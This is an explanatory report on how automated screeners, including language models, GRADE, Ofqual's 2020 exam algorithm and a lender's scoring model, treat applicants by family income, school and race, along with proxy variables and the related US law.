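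| Explain a problem | Income, college | Richer students got harder material | GPT-OSS 20B (2025) |
| Recommend universities | Financial background | Richer students got higher-ranked universities | Llama 3.1 (2024) |
| Hire by committee | University tier | Top-tier graduates, mostly in scores | GPT-5.4-mini (2026) |
| Review papers | University | Authors at famous universities | GPT-4o-mini (2024) |

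The table shows opposite results for Llama 3.1 on two tasks. It favored applicants with fee waivers when it gave reasons for its admissions decisions, but it recommended lower-ranked universities to poorer students. So a model can favor poorer students in one task and disadvantage them in another.

One possible reason is that the tasks require different judgments. Admissions decisions distribute something valuable, and much writing about admissions says that colleges should consider hardship. A recommendation or an explanation depends on predicting what the student can get into, afford or understand, and poorer students do have worse outcomes on average. The wording of the prompt may matter too, as it may have when models wrote programs to score applicants. Nobody has tested these ideas by giving one model the same applicant and changing only the question.

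### Why old results may not carry over

The best evidence that these effects can change over time comes from research on race. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of job candidates with identical qualifications but typically Black or typically White names. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose White candidates for a phone screen 2.12 percentage points more often than Black candidates. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference.

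The grading experiment used the same generation of OpenAI models as the experiment in which they favored White candidates. Newer models could show no class effect or the opposite one, so the grading result is weak evidence about a grader that a school might buy today.

The evidence for the start of this change is weaker because it comes from a single 2023 model. OpenAI's models moved from favoring White candidates in 2023 to favoring Black candidates in 2024, and showed no clear difference in 2026. Gao and colleagues suggest the pattern comes from changes in the later stages of training, when companies adjust a model's behavior, but they didn't test this. Comparing versions of the same model from before and after those stages would be one way to test it.

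A model with no average gap could still be making many decisions that depend on a name, because decisions favoring Black candidates and decisions favoring White candidates offset each other in the average. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest gap in favor of Black candidates, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. The published figures imply that about 2,180 of those decisions favored the Black candidate and 1,460 the White one.

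Prestige effects may last longer than racial ones. Howell and colleagues suggest that companies have trained models to avoid racial and gender bias but not to ignore famous universities. The résumé results fit that idea, since Llama 3.1 showed almost no effect of race or gender while its college effects became more common. In the hiring committees, models from 2026 still showed some preference for top-tier universities. But college effects became rarer in most of the model families that Iso and colleagues tested. The studies that found income effects in explanations and recommendations did not track those effects across model generations.

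## Scoring systems built from past decisions and outcomes

Unlike the language models in these experiments, which learned their associations from general text, other screeners learn from an institution's own records. Developers give the program past applications and their results, and it finds the combination of fields that best predicts those results. If family money affected the results, signs of money help predict them, and the program will use those signs even if nobody intended it to.

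### How a field gets its weight

Logistic regression, which Nghiem and colleagues used to analyze the language models' decisions, can also score new applicants. It adds up the weights of an applicant's fields, as before, and converts the sum into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

During training, the program compares its probabilities with the known results and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The developers choose the fields and the target (the result the program must predict), but not the weights.

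Suppose a college has records of 1,000 past applicants, all with the same grades and test scores:

| | Private school | Public school |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 600 |
| Admitted | 160 (40%) | 150 (25%) |
| Admitted students who earned good first-year grades | 96 (60%) | 99 (66%) |

If the target is admission, private school applicants have twice the odds of public school applicants (0.67 against 0.33), and "private school" gets a weight of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The program has no information about why the college admitted private school applicants at a higher rate. The college's readers may have liked the schools themselves or the longer recommendation letters that those schools write. If they liked the letters but the letters aren't in the data, the program gives school type the weight the letters would have received, and even a private school applicant with a poor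 letter gets a higher score.

If the model instead predicts good first-year grades, the odds are 1.50 for private school students and 1.94 for public school students. The weight on private school is therefore −0.26, so attending one now lowers an applicant's score. But this second model is trained only on the 310 students who were admitted. As in the Ivy-Plus comparison of grades, their unrecorded strengths could distort the result, so the negative weight might not hold for the 450 public school applicants the college rejected.

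A model trained to predict students' success avoids copying past decisions, but success can also depend on money. Suppose students with and without fee waivers are equally able, and 70% of those who can study full time do well. A third of the students with waivers work long hours to pay their rent, and only 50% of that third do well. About 63% of students with waivers therefore succeed, compared with 70% of those without, and a model trained on this outcome gives the waiver an odds ratio of about 0.74. The prediction is accurate, but a college that acted on it would reject people for a problem that a larger grant could fix.

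### A model of one college's decisions

*Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims, 2023) describes a model trained to predict admission at a selective US college. The college had used SAT and ACT scores to sort applications into top, middle and bottom pools. Staff read every file but started with the top pool. When the college stopped requiring scores during the pandemic, it needed another way to sort applications.

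The researchers used 13,248 applications from the 2019–20 season, excluding recruited athletes. The inputs included grades, class rank, courses, activities, honors, type of high school, legacy status, race and gender. They also included fee waivers, first-generation status and parents' education. The researchers removed SAT and ACT scores, names, addresses and high school names, and they had no transcripts or recommendation letters. The model could therefore use several household-level signs of income but not the ZIP code.

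They chose gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests and corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. A field has no single weight in such a model, so a fee waiver might count for more at one type of school than at another.

The researchers tested the model on 2,650 applications it had not been trained on, including 309 from students the college admitted. The college's SAT method had put 1,509 applicants in the top pool, which contained 82.5% of the admitted students. The 1,509 applicants the model rated highest included 91.9% of the admitted students, or about 29 more people. A random selection of that size would have included about 57%.

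The two methods also produced very different groups:

| | All applicants | Top pool by SAT | Top pool by model | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underrepresented minorities | 14.6% | 8.7% | 22.9% | 26.9% |
| Women | 29.2% | 28.6% | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Legacies | 3.0% | 3.6% | 5.0% | 9.1% |

These percentages imply that the model put about 89% of underrepresented minority applicants in the top pool, while the SAT method put 34% there. For legacies, the shares were about 95% with the model and 68% with the SAT method. The college had admitted roughly 35% of its legacy applicants and 11% of everyone else, and the model learned that pattern. A model trained on past decisions copies a college's efforts to admit a more diverse class along with its preference for graduates' children, because both help to predict who gets in.

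Lee and colleagues leave low-income and first-generation students to later research, so the published results don't show how low-income applicants fared or whether a fee waiver raised or lowered an applicant's position. Their paper lists family income among the model's sensitive inputs, although the standard Common App form doesn't ask for it.

The researchers defend the model as a way to organize reading, since people would still read every file. They recommend showing staff ten broad groups instead of a probability for each applicant. Within each group, the predicted admission rate was close to the actual rate. This shows that the model closely predicted the college's decisions at the group level, but it does not show whether those decisions were good. The researchers warn that "thoughtless use can also cement existing inequities."

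### When the applicant pool changes

A model that reproduces last year's decisions well can still be wrong about this year's. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) points out that when a stronger applicant appears, a college with a fixed number of places must reject someone it would otherwise have admitted. An ordinary model scores each applicant without considering the others. The paper proves that such a model can't fully reproduce any process that fills a fixed number of places.

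Ranking applicants by score and admitting the top ones solves the problem only if the college has a single order of preference. It fails for a school that gives half its places to the applicants with the best English scores and half to those with the best math scores, because who loses a place to a new applicant depends on which subject the new applicant is good at. In data on admissions to New York City high schools, Dong and colleagues found that predictions got worse as applicants differed more from those in the training data, and that they worsened more for schools with less stable rules.

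Suppose a college tries to balance its class by admitting about 200 students with fee waivers, a sign of low income, each year. If the number who apply rises from 1,000 to 1,480, their chance of admission falls from 20% to 13.5%. Common App recorded the same 48% increase in waiver-eligible applicants between 2019–20 and 2022–23. A model trained in 2019–20 would still use the old rate and overestimate the chances of later applicants with waivers.

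### GRADE and the applicant's earlier university

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin began using a system called GRADE for PhD admissions in 2013. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) trained it on 1,467 applications from the previous four years and then used it to score 588 new ones.

GRADE used the applicant's earlier university in two ways. One was the department's own record of admitting people from there. The data included 714 universities, so many had sent only one or two applicants, and a raw admission rate of 0% or 100% would have meant little. The developers therefore mixed each university's record with a starting estimate:

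estimated rate = (*a* + admitted) / (*a* + *b* + admitted + rejected)

They set *a* and *b* so that the starting estimate, *a* / (*a* + *b*), matched the admission rate for universities with at most two applicants. Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 9, which gives a starting estimate of 10%. A university with 8 admissions from 20 applicants gets 9/30, or 30%. One that has sent nobody stays at 10%. One whose only three applicants all failed gets 1/13, or 8%, and the next person from there starts slightly lower because the department rejected three strangers. (GRADE used the logarithm of the odds instead of the rate, but the idea is the same.)

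The other measure came from professors, who sorted universities into "elite," "good" and "other." Any university missing from the first two lists was "other."

The training method penalized large weights, which left only 58 of 427 features with a nonzero weight. One of the strongest features was the department's record with the applicant's last university. Very high grades also earned extra credit if they came from an elite university.

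Waters and Miikkulainen treated these features as estimates of a university's quality. But a university's name is also a sign of family income, so an excellent student who had chosen a cheap college near home could score lower than an equally good student from a famous one. The paper includes no data on income, so it can't show how often that happened.

GRADE predicted 87.1% of the 2013 decisions correctly, only a little better than the 84.4% it would have achieved by rejecting everyone. It was more useful for finding clear rejections. Only the 148 applicants in the middle range needed full reviews, while the 27 at the top and 413 at the bottom could get a quick check. The developers estimated that this cut reviewing time from 549 hours to 145. They told reviewers to use the quick check to look for things GRADE had missed, including publications, awards and unusual home institutions.

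That instruction was a sensible safeguard, but the reviewers still saw the score. Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, told Inside Higher Ed that an algorithm's recommendation to reject someone "will inevitably bias the way you look at" the file. There was also a risk of a feedback loop, which the paper doesn't test for. The developers expected GRADE to improve as each year's decisions added to its training data, but GRADE had influenced those decisions. If low scores led to more rejections from a little-known university, retraining would further lower the score of the next applicant from there.

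The developers told critics that GRADE only reproduced what the committee already did. They also reported that gender, ethnicity and national origin got zero weight when they included those fields in the model, and took this as evidence that the department judged academic merit. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the penalty removes small effects and a field can get zero weight if others contain the same information. Critics argued that GRADE could undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities in this way. Manish Raghavan, a researcher on algorithmic bias, was surprised that nobody seemed to have compared scores across demographic groups.

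The university gave two reasons for dropping the system. In a December 1, 2020 tweet quoted by the AI Incident Database, the department said it had phased out GRADE because it was aware of "the potential to encode bias." A university spokesperson told Inside Higher Ed that changes in the data and software had made it too hard to maintain. According to Texas Standard, the department had stopped using it in early 2020. The criticism on Twitter came in November 2020, so it probably prompted the announcement but not the decision.

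### England's 2020 exam grades

Many students in England take A-level exams at 18, and universities use the grades, from A* down to E, to decide who gets a place. The government canceled the exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, had to estimate the grade each student would have achieved. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method.

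Teachers proposed a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Their grades were generous, with an A or better for 37.7% of entries, compared with about a quarter in 2019. Ofqual therefore kept the rankings but, except in small classes, replaced the grades. For each subject at each school, it calculated the share of students who should reach a given grade:

this year's share = past share + *r* × (prediction for this year's students − prediction for past students)

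The past share came from the school's results over the previous three years. The predictions came from national data on how students with similar exam results at 16 usually did at A level. The factor *r* reduced the adjustment when some students' earlier results were missing.

In Ofqual's example, a school has 35 students in a subject, and 42.7% of its past students earned a B or better. National data predict 43.7% for this year's students and 38.3% for the past ones, so this year's class looks somewhat stronger. With *r* at 0.89, the school's share rises by 0.89 times the 5.4-point difference, to 47.5%. That is 16.6 students, rounded to 17. The student ranked eighteenth gets a C, even if the teacher proposed an A. A final national adjustment could still move students who were close to a boundary.

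The formula therefore used a school's past results as a proxy for how well its current students would have done. A student's own results at 16 mattered only through their effect on the whole class. If nobody at a school had earned an A* in three years and this year's class looked no stronger, the formula predicted no A* grades, however good the top student was. This is the ecological fallacy again, but it uses a school's history instead of a ZIP code's median income.

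Ofqual's main defense was fairness between schools, because accepting every teacher's grades would have put students with strict teachers at a disadvantage to students with generous ones. Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020) also reports a test on 2019 data. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of students came within one grade of their real result. But one grade can decide whether a student gets a university place. The test also assumed that teachers had ranked everyone correctly, and it left out schools with fewer than ten entries in a subject.

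### Why small classes got higher grades

Results from a handful of students are a poor basis for a forecast, so Ofqual relied more on teachers' grades in small classes. It measured size with a harmonic mean, a type of average that stays low if either number is low:

size = 1 / (0.5 / students this year + 0.5 / students in past years)

Below a size of 5, the teachers' grades stood. Above 15, only the formula counted. In between, the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − size) / 10. Suppose that at three schools the teachers propose an A or better for half the class and the formula predicts a quarter:

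| Students this year | Students in past three years | Size | Weight of teachers' grades | Share with A or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 100% | 50% |
| 8 | 24 | 12 | 30% | 32.5% |
| 32 | 96 | 48 | 0% | 25% |

The teachers are equally generous at all three schools, but only the smallest class gets the full benefit.

When the results came out in August, the share of grades at A or above had risen most at independent schools, the English term for private schools that charge fees:

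| Type of school | 2019 | 2020, by algorithm | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive (non-selective state) | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy (state-funded) | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and other colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

FFT Education Datalab (2020), a group that analyzes school data, attributed most of the independent schools' gain to class size. It estimated that about one in ten of their A-level entries was in a subject with five or fewer students at that school, more than at any other type of school. The independent schools also already had more top grades, so a general rise would add more points there. That could explain why they gained more points than comprehensive schools, since the two groups' shares grew at similar rates from 2019, by 10.7% and 10.1%. But it wouldn't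 explain why the share at the colleges, which often teach large classes, grew by only 1.5%.

The results by subject support the class-size explanation more strongly. In Latin, 72% of schools had classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades, and the share of A grades or better was 19.7 points above the national prediction. In psychology, the figures were 8% and 0.5 points. Ofqual's rule did not mention money, but fee-paying schools are often small and can afford to teach Latin to three people, so the rule helped their students more.

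Ofqual had expected small classes to get generous grades. It considered lowering everyone else's grades to keep the national average steady, but decided that this would harm students in large classes. It analysed students' backgrounds and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. But Tes' *Ofqual missed A-level private school bonus* (2020) reported that the regulator had not considered the model's built-in advantage for private schools.

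The decision to award the teachers' grades instead came on August 17, according to a notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Students kept the algorithm's grade if it was higher, as FE News' *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) notes. The change helped students whose grades the formula had lowered, about 39% of A-level entries, but it did not close the gap between school types. According to Schools Week (2020), the final share of A and A* grades was 60.9% at independent schools, up 16.6 points from 2019, and 35.7% at state schools, up 12.7. The increase at state schools was proportionally larger, but the gap grew from 21.3 to 25.2 points. The algorithm's small-class rule had favored independent schools, and in percentage points the teachers' grades did too.

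### A college's default rate in a loan decision

Lenders have also judged applicants by their college's record. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025) accused Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans, of unfair lending.

The case centered on the cohort default rate, a federal figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. The settlement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, says Earnest included this rate in its scoring model for refinancing until September 2017. A higher total score brought a better interest rate. The attorney general alleged that the default rate made the model more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones, in both approvals and loan terms. The settlement doesn't specify how much more likely and makes no allegation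 about family income.

Earnest's staff chose this first model's fields and weights based on what they thought would predict default, not by training it on loan results. The attorney general alleged that the company designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate the earlier decisions. If so, the later model was trained to match decisions based on the staff's guesses, and it could have learned their preferences without any evidence that those preferences predicted default.

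A college's default rate contains some information about risk, because its former students may have similar job prospects. But it also reflects their families' money, since a borrower whose parents can cover a few missed payments is less likely to default. If two nurses have the same salary, debts and credit history, but one attended a college with a 3% default rate and the other a college with a 12% rate, a lender that used the rate would offer the second nurse a worse deal because other former students defaulted. Under Phelps's formula, the group average should get little weight here, because someone who refinances usually has a job and a payment record that the lender can check.

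The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups. It said that staff who declined an application had to choose the reason from a menu that, at various times, lacked some of the education fields in the models. An applicant the model had marked down for their college could therefore have received a letter giving a different reason. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders.

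Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of law. It said it settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation, and the agreement is not an admission. No court decided whether using the default rate was unlawful.

Under the settlement, Earnest pays $2.5 million and may not use the cohort default rate or a college's rank in any current or future model. It must test its lending models every year for compliance with fair lending law, keep records of the data and settings behind each one, and give rejected applicants specific and accurate reasons. It must also review its own compliance and report to the attorney general, then report again each year for the next three years.

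## Removing the fields or reading them in context

Earnest settled by agreeing to take a college's default rate out of its lending models. Many people would treat fee waivers and ZIP codes the same way. Their argument has three steps:

1. A sign of family income is not an achievement, so it should not affect an applicant's rating.
2. A screener cannot use information it never receives.
3. If a college deletes the field, the ratings will therefore reflect only merit.

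Contextual reading depends on facts that are not achievements, such as the number of AP courses a school offers. This is a reason not to remove fields such as fee waivers and parents' degrees just because applicants did not earn them.

The second step is true of the deleted field but often false of the information in it.

### Why information survives deletion

A screener can recover much of what a deleted field revealed because other fields carry some of the same information, which is called redundant encoding. Suppose a college deletes the fee-waiver answer but keeps first-generation status and ZIP code. A rough calculation from Common App's figures, assuming the two remaining fields are independent within each waiver group, gives a first-generation applicant from a below-median ZIP code about a 79% chance of being eligible for a waiver, compared with about 10% for an applicant with neither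 characteristic. Overlap between the two fields probably brings the real figures closer together, while essays and activities would add clues.

When a model learns from past decisions, training moves some of the deleted field's weight onto the fields that overlap with it. Suppose a college's readers admitted 20% of applicants without waivers and 10% of equally strong applicants with them, and ignored first-generation status. The college deletes the waiver field and trains a model on those decisions, leaving first-generation status as the only hint of income. With Common App's 2022 numbers, the model would learn these rates:

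| | Applicants per 1,000 | Readers admitted | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation, waiver | 226 | 10% | 13.9% |
| First-generation, no waiver | 147 | 20% | 13.9% |
| Not first-generation, waiver | 97 | 10% | 18.5% |
| Not first-generation, no waiver | 530 | 20% | 18.5% |

Deletion reduces the bias here. The average estimate is 15.3% for applicants with waivers and 17.5% for those without, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to about 2. But the 147 first-generation applicants without waivers now get lower scores because of a bias that did not affect them before.

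When the field is deleted, the share of the gap that remains equals the share of the field's variation that the other fields explain. Here that is 0.47 squared, or 22%. Each additional clue in the file can raise that share.

Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes the same process in reverse. In its hypothetical lending model, a change of last name and the number of joint bank accounts each explain half of the variation in loan defaults. Once marital status is added, neither explains any of it, because both were only proxies for divorce.

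The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a less obvious remedy in 2011. Developers keep the sensitive field while training the model, so that its weight doesn't shift to other fields, and give every applicant the same value for it when scoring. In the waiver example, first-generation status would get no weight and everyone would score the same. This method works only if the college has recorded the sensitive field.

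### Cues left in anonymised résumés

A ready-made language model hasn't been trained on the college's own decisions, so deleting a field doesn't change its weights, and the model can still respond to whatever remains in the file. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether hiding the obvious identifiers is enough, using anonymised résumés in Singapore. The study concerns ethnicity and gender, not family income.

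The researchers had a language model write one résumé, without a name, for each of 100 real job descriptions. They then made 40 versions of each résumé by adding a short section on languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies, with five versions for each combination of four ethnic groups and two genders. For example, speaking Tamil and volunteering at a temple suggested an Indian applicant, and building custom PCs suggested a man. Including the 100 originals, 18 language models judged 4,100 résumés.

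Models could infer both ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. The researchers also removed the added items one at a time and asked one model, Gemini 3 Flash, to guess again. The table shows its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect:

| Items left in the résumé | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
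| Languages, activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |

In the gender results, several weak cues together made a strong one. An employer who deleted only the hobbies would have left gender fairly easy to guess. Deleting the whole section stopped the inference, which supports thorough deletion. The ethnicity test is less informative than it looks because the researchers always removed languages last, so the results don't show whether the model could have guessed ethnicity from mosque volunteering alone.

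The added cues also changed decisions. In one setting, the models scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers recorded whether each group had at least one résumé with the top score for a job. Qualifications were identical, so every group should have had a top-scoring résumé for every job. On average, a group had one for only about 30% of jobs, and the best and worst groups were 6 percentage points apart. Résumés suggesting Chinese men did best most often, while those suggesting Malay and Indian women tended to rank lowest. Asking the models for reasons slightly increased the average gap, but some models improved and others got worse.

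Some of the added items, such as a robotics club, could reasonably have counted as evidence of skill. But when the researchers changed only the stated language, the version associated with Chinese applicants still won most often in all four models. The gaps between groups are modest given how stereotyped the cues were, and Tan and colleagues do not treat them as estimates of real discrimination. No published study appears to have run the same test for income, by removing the waiver, parents' education, address and school and then checking whether models still treated richer and poorer applicants differently.

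### Removing race from a ranking model

Sometimes the remaining fields do not make up for the missing one. In *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (2024), Jinsook Lee, Emma Harvey and colleagues removed race from a model that ranked college applicants for review. The model was similar to one Lee and colleagues had built in 2023 to replace sorting by SAT score. The share of underrepresented minority applicants in the top-ranked group fell by more than half, while the group's academic records hardly improved. The other fields evidently contained too little information about race to reproduce the preference the model had learned.

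The rankings were also unstable. When the researchers retrained the model on different samples of the data, at most 9% of applicants were consistently in the top 20%. Removing race made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants.

The two studies show that a few lines on a résumé can reveal ethnicity, while a longer set of admissions data may not replace a deleted race field. A college therefore has to measure how much the remaining data in its own files reveals about the fields it deletes. It also needs to know whether the screener favored or penalized disadvantaged applicants before the deletion. Most of the models in the simulated admissions office favored applicants with fee waivers and first-generation status, so hiding those two fields would probably have lowered disadvantaged applicants' chances.

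### A grade and the school behind it

Deleting these fields also does not guarantee that a rating reflects only merit, because grades mean little without information about the school. Suppose two applicants both have a grade average of 3.8. The first attends a school where the mean is 3.6 and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) is 0.2, and the second attends a school where the mean is 2.8 and the standard deviation is 0.5. A screener given only the applicants' averages would treat them as equal, even though the first is one standard deviation above the school's mean and the second is two.

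*Contextualized High School Performance* (2023), by Michael Bastedo and colleagues, used statewide student records and found that students who had done well compared with others at their high school tended to get better college grades and were more likely to graduate. Relative performance can therefore help predict success in college, and a college can use it for that reason alone.

Relative performance is a poor substitute for the original record, though. An excellent student at Stuyvesant may be only average there, and a student who moves to a weaker school rises in rank without learning anything. In a small school, one or two unusual classmates can change a student's rank. Contextual reading works best when the reader knows both the student's achievements and their circumstances.

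People seem to use information about an applicant's high school when they have it. In an experiment published in 2017, Bastedo and Nicholas Bowman asked 311 admissions officers to judge fictional applicants. Officers who got detailed information about the applicants' high schools were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to admit a low-income applicant from a weak school than officers who got less.

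### What Landscape gave admissions officers

The College Board offered colleges a free tool for contextual reading, called Landscape, from 2016 until 2025. As College Board (2024) describes it, Landscape provided three kinds of information:

- basic facts about the high school, including its location, the size of the senior class, the share of students eligible for free or reduced-price lunch, AP results, and average SAT scores at the colleges its students went to
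- the applicant's test score next to the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles at the same school
- six indicators for the neighborhood and the high school, covering college attendance, household structure, median family income, housing stability, education levels and crime

The tool averaged the six indicators into one number for the neighborhood and one for the high school. Both ran from 1 to 100 relative to the US average, and higher numbers meant more disadvantage. An admissions officer could see, for example, that an applicant's SAT score of 1250 was above the 75th percentile at a school in a very poor area.

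Landscape contained only area-level information, apart from the test score, which the college supplied itself. College Board's *Landscape* page describes the data as general information about where a student lives and learns. Like ZIP codes, Landscape could therefore make a rich family in a poor area look disadvantaged.

A 2022 Brookings Institution study, summarized in Insight Into Academia's *College Board Ends Admissions Tool Amid Federal Pressure*, found that colleges that used Landscape made slightly more offers to students from disadvantaged schools and neighborhoods. Enrollment hardly changed, except where colleges also used the tool to decide financial aid. That exception makes sense, because a student who can't afford a college gains little from an offer.

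Julie Park, who led the study of Common App activity lists, makes a similar point in an op-ed excerpted in the University of Maryland's *RIP Landscape*. She writes that the most comprehensive study of Landscape found better chances of admission for low-income applicants but no gain in racial diversity.

The College Board ended Landscape in September 2025. Its statement, *An Update on Landscape*, refers to changes in federal and state policy on demographic and geographic information, and says the organization developed the tool without using data on race. Colleges can still look up census figures and school reports themselves, but they no longer have a standard format for comparing thousands of schools.

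### Four ways to handle the fields

**Deleting the fields** is simple and suits tasks for which family background is irrelevant. UNC, for example, sends essays without identifying information to the company that scores their grammar. The evidence for deletion is mixed when the task is to judge the whole applicant, because it can leave some of the information in place and remove context that a fair reading needs.

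**Another option is to show the fields only to people.** The software scores a file without them, and an admissions officer then reads the score together with the context. The research on Landscape and the experiment with 311 officers suggest that people can use context well, but neither included an automated score. There appears to be no direct evidence on this arrangement. One risk is that the software, lacking information about a school's limited courses, gives an applicant a low score and the officer doesn't fully correct for it.

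Selective schools can adjust for family income by a stated rule, as Montgomery County, Maryland, does for its selective middle schools. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), students qualify for a lottery by their test scores, and those at richer schools need higher scores. Anyone can check such a rule, and it treats identical cases the same way. But it relies on area-level information, so a poor child at a rich school has to meet the higher standard.

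*Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* describes a more precise, theoretical rule. A college first estimates each applicant's skill as accurately as possible, using group information. If it wants only the highest skill, it admits the applicants with the highest estimates. If it also wants more students from a disadvantaged group, it ranks applicants within each group and takes the best from each. The college then has to state how much it values the second goal instead of hiding that choice in its estimates of skill. The analysis ignores legal limits, which matter a great deal if the groups are racial.

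A clear rule can still rely on an untested score. Philadelphia's 2022 policy for selective high schools required a 90-minute essay, which a program called MI Write scored out of 30. Two schools required 22 points and two required 17. Joshua Wilson, an expert on automated scoring, told city council members that the tool was "deliberately designed not to evaluate content" (Hardiman, 2026, *Sargent v. School District of Philadelphia*). He knew of no research showing that the scores predicted success at the schools. The district later dropped the computer-graded essay, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

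A college can leave the fields in, tell the model how to use them, and test whether it does. In the simulated hiring committees, specific instructions worked much better than a general reminder to avoid bias. But that experiment didn't include fee waivers or parents' education, so a college can't assume an instruction about those fields would work.

The college would have to take a sample of its own files, change one field at a time, and compare the ratings. It should also change related clues together, since removing a waiver may have little effect if the essay still mentions free school lunches. No college appears to have published such a test of its own tool.

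### When a neutral field becomes a racial preference

In the US, the choice among these designs also depends on the law, because many signs of income correlate with race. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court allowed colleges to consider an applicant's account of how race had affected their life. But it also wrote that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly," and warned colleges against using essays or other means to rebuild the system it had prohibited.

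Fagan notes that the dissenting justices listed socioeconomic status and whether an applicant's parents went to college among the race-neutral factors that colleges could still use. It remains unclear when using such a factor becomes an indirect way of selecting by race.

Courts mainly look at purpose when deciding whether a college may use a field that correlates with race. Hardiman, a federal appeals judge, explains that decision-makers have a discriminatory purpose if they adopt a policy at least partly "because of" its effect on a racial group, not merely "in spite of" it. Knowing about the correlation is not enough. A college could therefore lawfully use a field that correlates fairly strongly with race to find poor students, but choosing a field with a weaker correlation to change the racial makeup of its class could be illegal.

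On July 30, 2025, the Justice Department released a memo from Attorney General Pam Bondi to federal agencies. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the memo treats "ostensibly neutral criteria" as unlawful when an institution intentionally uses them as substitutes for race. One example is recruiting in areas chosen primarily for their racial composition. Insight Into Academia's *DOJ Memo Warns Colleges* reports that the memo also casts doubt on policies that consider socioeconomic background and personal hardship.

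The Justice Department's announcement, *Justice Department Releases Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025), calls the memo's best practices non-binding. According to Advancing Justice – AAJC's *What You Need to Know* (2025), civil rights groups responded that courts, not agencies, have the final say on what federal laws mean. Under the wording DLA Piper quotes, a college could still recruit in areas chosen because they are poor. But Cooley (2025), another law firm, links the memo to a Justice Department initiative to pursue recipients of federal funds under the False Claims Act. A college may well drop a lawful practice to avoid that risk.

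The department was still accusing colleges of racial discrimination in admissions in 2026. In August, it accused Duke's law school of favoring Black applicants. Fortune's *DOJ accuses Duke law school of favoring Black applicants* (2026) quotes Harmeet Dhillon, a department official, objecting to the use of "diversity" essay questions to identify applicants of preferred races. As of August 31, George Washington University was the latest college accused, according to Higher Ed Dive's *The colleges facing DOJ accusations of racial discrimination in admissions* (2026).

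### Philadelphia's ZIP codes and Maryland's school poverty levels

The Philadelphia school district's policy automatically admitted qualified applicants from six ZIP codes to any of the four selective high schools they applied to. Qualified applicants from elsewhere entered a lottery for the remaining places. Three parents sued, and on February 2, 2026, the Third Circuit federal appeals court overturned a ruling that had favored the district.

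Black and Hispanic residents made up 65% to 95% of the population in five of the six ZIP codes. In the sixth, the largest group was white. The district had also published a goal of raising the Black and Hispanic share of qualified eighth graders from 33.8% to at least 52%, and it had announced the policy as a result of an equity review. Hardiman concluded that this evidence could support a finding that the district used ZIP codes as a proxy for race.

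The district had evidence for its account too. The official whose office selected the ZIP codes testified that the office chose those with the fewest students at the four schools and did not consider race. At one school, Asian students made up 38% of qualified applicants and 39% of those admitted. The appeals court sent the case back for a judge or jury to weigh the evidence, so the policy may still be found lawful.

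*Third Circuit Finds Zip Codes May Be Impermissible Proxy for Race*, by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, lists three things that mattered in the ruling: the racial makeup of the ZIP codes, the decisive benefit of automatic admission, and the link to the district's racial goals. A small allowance for poverty with no racial target would be easier to defend.

An area-level field can also miss individuals. In this case, the lead plaintiff's daughter is Black and qualified academically, but she lived outside the six ZIP codes and did not get into her first-choice school.

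On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case against Montgomery County, whose admissions rules consider the poverty level of students' current schools. The parents who sued argue that the district designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans. The Fourth Circuit rejected their case because Asian Americans' share of admitted students was still at least as large as their share of applicants.

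The Supreme Court will consider whether challengers must show that a group did worse than its share of the applicant pool. ABC News quotes the parents' lawyers as arguing that this requirement would let a government set racial targets, hit them, and avoid any inquiry into its intent. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, agrees with the parents and thinks evidence of a racial motive should shift the burden of proof to the government. The district's lawyers call the policy "a colorblind lottery."

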